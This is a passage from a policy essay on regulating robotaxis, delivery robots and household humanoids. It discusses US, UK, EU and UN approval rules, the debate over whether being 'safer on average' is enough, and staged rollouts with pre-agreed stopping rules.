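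A separate federal rule on assessing these vehicles' performance is at an even earlier stage. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) lists it as an advance notice, in which an agency asks for comments before proposing a rule. A binding standard therefore looks unlikely before 2029. Until then, NHTSA will depend mainly on recalls, which a company has to make only after somebody has found a defect, usually on a public road.

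### Approval in Britain, the EU and the UN

Britain has allowed companies to apply for permits to carry passengers without a driver since 15 May 2026. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve opened London's first robotaxi service on 3 September without such a permit. Their cars have ordinary minicab licences, so a licensed driver in each car is legally responsible for the journey. At that point, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the driverless permit. The government is still preparing the full approval scheme, and in June it consulted on the safety principles ministers will use to judge each vehicle. Waymo plans to open to the public in London in 2027, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

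The EU has an approval scheme for fully automated vehicles. Its rules, published on EUR-Lex, require tests as well as documents in which the maker shows that the system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment from March 2026, is in force and adds requirements for automated valet parking.

The UN rules from June come in two versions, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one that other countries, such as the United States, can adapt. The approval version, Regulation 185, does not yet apply anywhere. Countries have six months to object under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The EU can then make it compulsory or accept it as an alternative to its own rules (European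 Commission, 2025).

GlobalAutoRegs reports that both UN versions rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release than on tests with a pass mark. This approach suits a product that can pass every standard test and still misread a family waving it on. But it gives officials the difficult job of judging the company's argument. In October, British officials pointed out that Regulation 185 contains some requirements with no specific provision for assessing them. Two countries could therefore reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

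### Pavements and homes

Local politicians, including Chicago's, often decide where delivery robots may go, and they do so with much less evidence. The end date of Chicago's pilot at least forces a decision. But councils have no public figures on how often robots block wheelchairs or whether the rate is rising. A council could make further permits conditional on the random sample of encounters described earlier, classified by someone the companies don't employ.

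Neither of the two standards that look relevant to a humanoid in the home fits well. ISO 13482 covers robots that serve, carry or physically assist people outside industry. The draft ISO 25785-1 covers self-balancing robots, but only in industry. According to *ISO 25785-1* on the legal website Humanoid Liability, the draft also excludes inherently dangerous loads. A pan of hot oil would presumably count as one, so even in a factory the standard would not cover a self-balancing robot carrying it, which is the combination that matters most in the kitchen. The final version is due in 2027 at the earliest.

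Meeting a standard is also different from getting approval. In the United States, ordinary household machines don't need approval before sale, and the consumer safety regulator mostly acts afterwards. In the EU, makers of most machines declare their own compliance with the law, although the 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an outside check when self-learning software performs a safety function. A company could therefore probably sell a humanoid robot to a family with a young child without any official having tested it.

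### Is safer on average enough?

Officials who approve a product also have to decide how safe it must be. One view is that they should release it as soon as it is safer than people are on average. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and switching entirely to existing automated cars would reduce them by 10%. If regulators wait five years for better cars, 500 people will die who would have lived if the 
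country had switched immediately. Nobody can identify them, because nobody knows which crashes the switch would have prevented, but on this view their deaths matter as much as those of people hit by robotaxis. Koopman and Widen (2024) oppose this view in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They credit a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves with popularising the 10% figure.

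The number of lives lost to a delay depends on whether it also slows later growth. An early fleet that drives 200 million miles a year replaces human driving that would have caused about two deaths, so delaying only that fleet for a year would lose at most about two lives. If the delay also pushes back all later growth by a year, the country eventually loses a year of benefits at full scale, which is 100 lives in this example. The lives lost to delay are therefore a strong reason against holding up the whole technology, but a weak one against keeping cars off one kind of road for a few months.

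Koopman and Widen argue that a lower overall death rate doesn't justify a known, repeated hazard to a particular group. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. Hardly anyone would accept this, and the law doesn't let people trade harms this way either, since a driver with a perfect forty-year record still has to answer for running a red light drunk. A company that knowingly leaves a fault in thousands of cars does something worse than a driver whose attention lapses, because the company has made a decision.

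Comparing a car that has automated driving with the average car can lead people to credit the automation for safety that comes from another technology. A new car may crash less than the average car because it has automatic emergency braking. Even if switching on its automated driving made it more dangerous than the same car driven by hand, it could still crash less than the average car.

The strictest version of their position goes too far. They cite a European ethics report that recommends that no category of road user face more risk, even if total risk falls. Antilock brakes reduced fatal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals but increased those in which cars ran off the road, so this rule might have kept them off the market. It's also easy to find a group that seems worse off by chance. If a regulator checks 100 groups and autonomous cars make no difference to any of them, two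 or three will probably look significantly worse off.

Koopman and Widen have a stronger case when a maker could reasonably prevent a pattern. The two sides conflict less here than they seem to, because regulators rarely have to choose between full release and a full ban. If a fleet drives 5% of its miles near schools when buses are loading, keeping it away at those times gives up roughly 5% of the benefit while engineers fix the fault. The Austin school district asked Waymo for something like this, and the company refused. Waymo's low average crash rate was a poor reason to refuse, though it did support keeping the fleet on the road.

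The conflict arises over hazards that nobody can yet fix or avoid, such as a small extra risk to cyclists on every street. If self-driving cars save many more people than they endanger, the case for release seems stronger to me than the case for an outright ban, though the cyclists could fairly demand that the company publish the figures and pay for the harm.

Britain's proposed standard combines the two views. By law, the safety principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The government's consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), argues against a higher standard because nobody has defined one and it would delay the benefits. When an earlier government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. One respondent to a later call for evidence warned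 of behavioural adaptation: a higher standard could make the cars so cautious that human drivers would become more aggressive around them.

The consultation proposes to judge careful driving by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and interacting well with other road users. The advantage is that driving past a loading school bus counts as a failure, however good the car's average safety record is. But the government assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. An examiner can pass a human learner after less than an hour partly because the learner already knows what a police officer wants and how children behave. Software that drives equally well for an hour may lack that knowledge.

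### Releasing a product in stages

Regulators also need to know less at the start if they widen a product's use in steps. In the earlier example, a company whose robot spent a year in 1,000 homes without seriously injuring anyone could not rule out 3,000 serious injuries a year in a million homes. In 5,000 homes, the same upper limit of 3 per 1,000 means up to 15 serious injuries a year. If the year in 5,000 homes also passes without one, the upper limit falls to 0.6 per 1,000, and the company can move to 25,000 homes, where the new limit again means up to about 15 a year.

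The company would reach a million homes in the sixth year if it multiplied the number of homes by five each year. It would lose sales for several years, and families who would benefit from the robot would have to wait. The calculation assumes that later homes resemble earlier ones and that the robot doesn't change, so the company should go back a stage or two after a major software update.

The company and regulator need to agree beforehand what result will stop the expansion. A fleet that has an incident about every two weeks, as with the closed freeway lanes, can go four weeks without one by luck, even if a fix did nothing. Over a year it will almost certainly have at least one such spell, and a company that can choose when to expand could do so right after it. A rule set in advance prevents this. It might specify which four weeks count, halt the service if any car enters a lane where people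 are working, and require a review if close following doubles.

NHTSA's exemption for the robotaxi company Zoox includes one part of a staged release, a cap of 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Oversight can change as the technology develops. The announcement lists no result that would end the exemption early. A cap limits harm while it lasts, but without a stopping rule it gives no reason to think the next stage will be safe.

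Habits may also take longer to form than a stage lasts. If families take 18 months to become careless about keeping children out of the kitchen, the company in the example will have expanded to 5,000 homes before it sees the first signs. So it should keep studying the original 1,000 homes, which will always be at least a year ahead of the rest. A robotaxi company could do the same with the first district it served.

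The main ethical problem is that bystanders take part in the test without being asked. Researchers who film pedestrians usually need approval from an ethics board, whereas a company with a permit can expose the same pedestrians to a new version of its software every six weeks. Koopman and Widen describe this as transferring risk to present road users for the benefit of future ones. California requires companies to tell local authorities which roads they will use and when, but residents of those roads can't refuse. Giving them that right would be impractical, because one objector could then keep the cars off a street that everybody uses.

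A regulator can still make the arrangement fairer by publishing the stopping rules, giving residents an easy way to report problems and not starting every trial in the same neighbourhoods. Some cities can also let others go first. Washington, DC, which does not yet allow driverless operation, is considering a bill that would cap the number of vehicles. The Eno Center for Transportation reports that the bill's sponsor, Charles Allen, sees an advantage in being a "second mover". The city would learn from mistakes made in places such as Phoenix and San Francisco, where residents would bear the harm.
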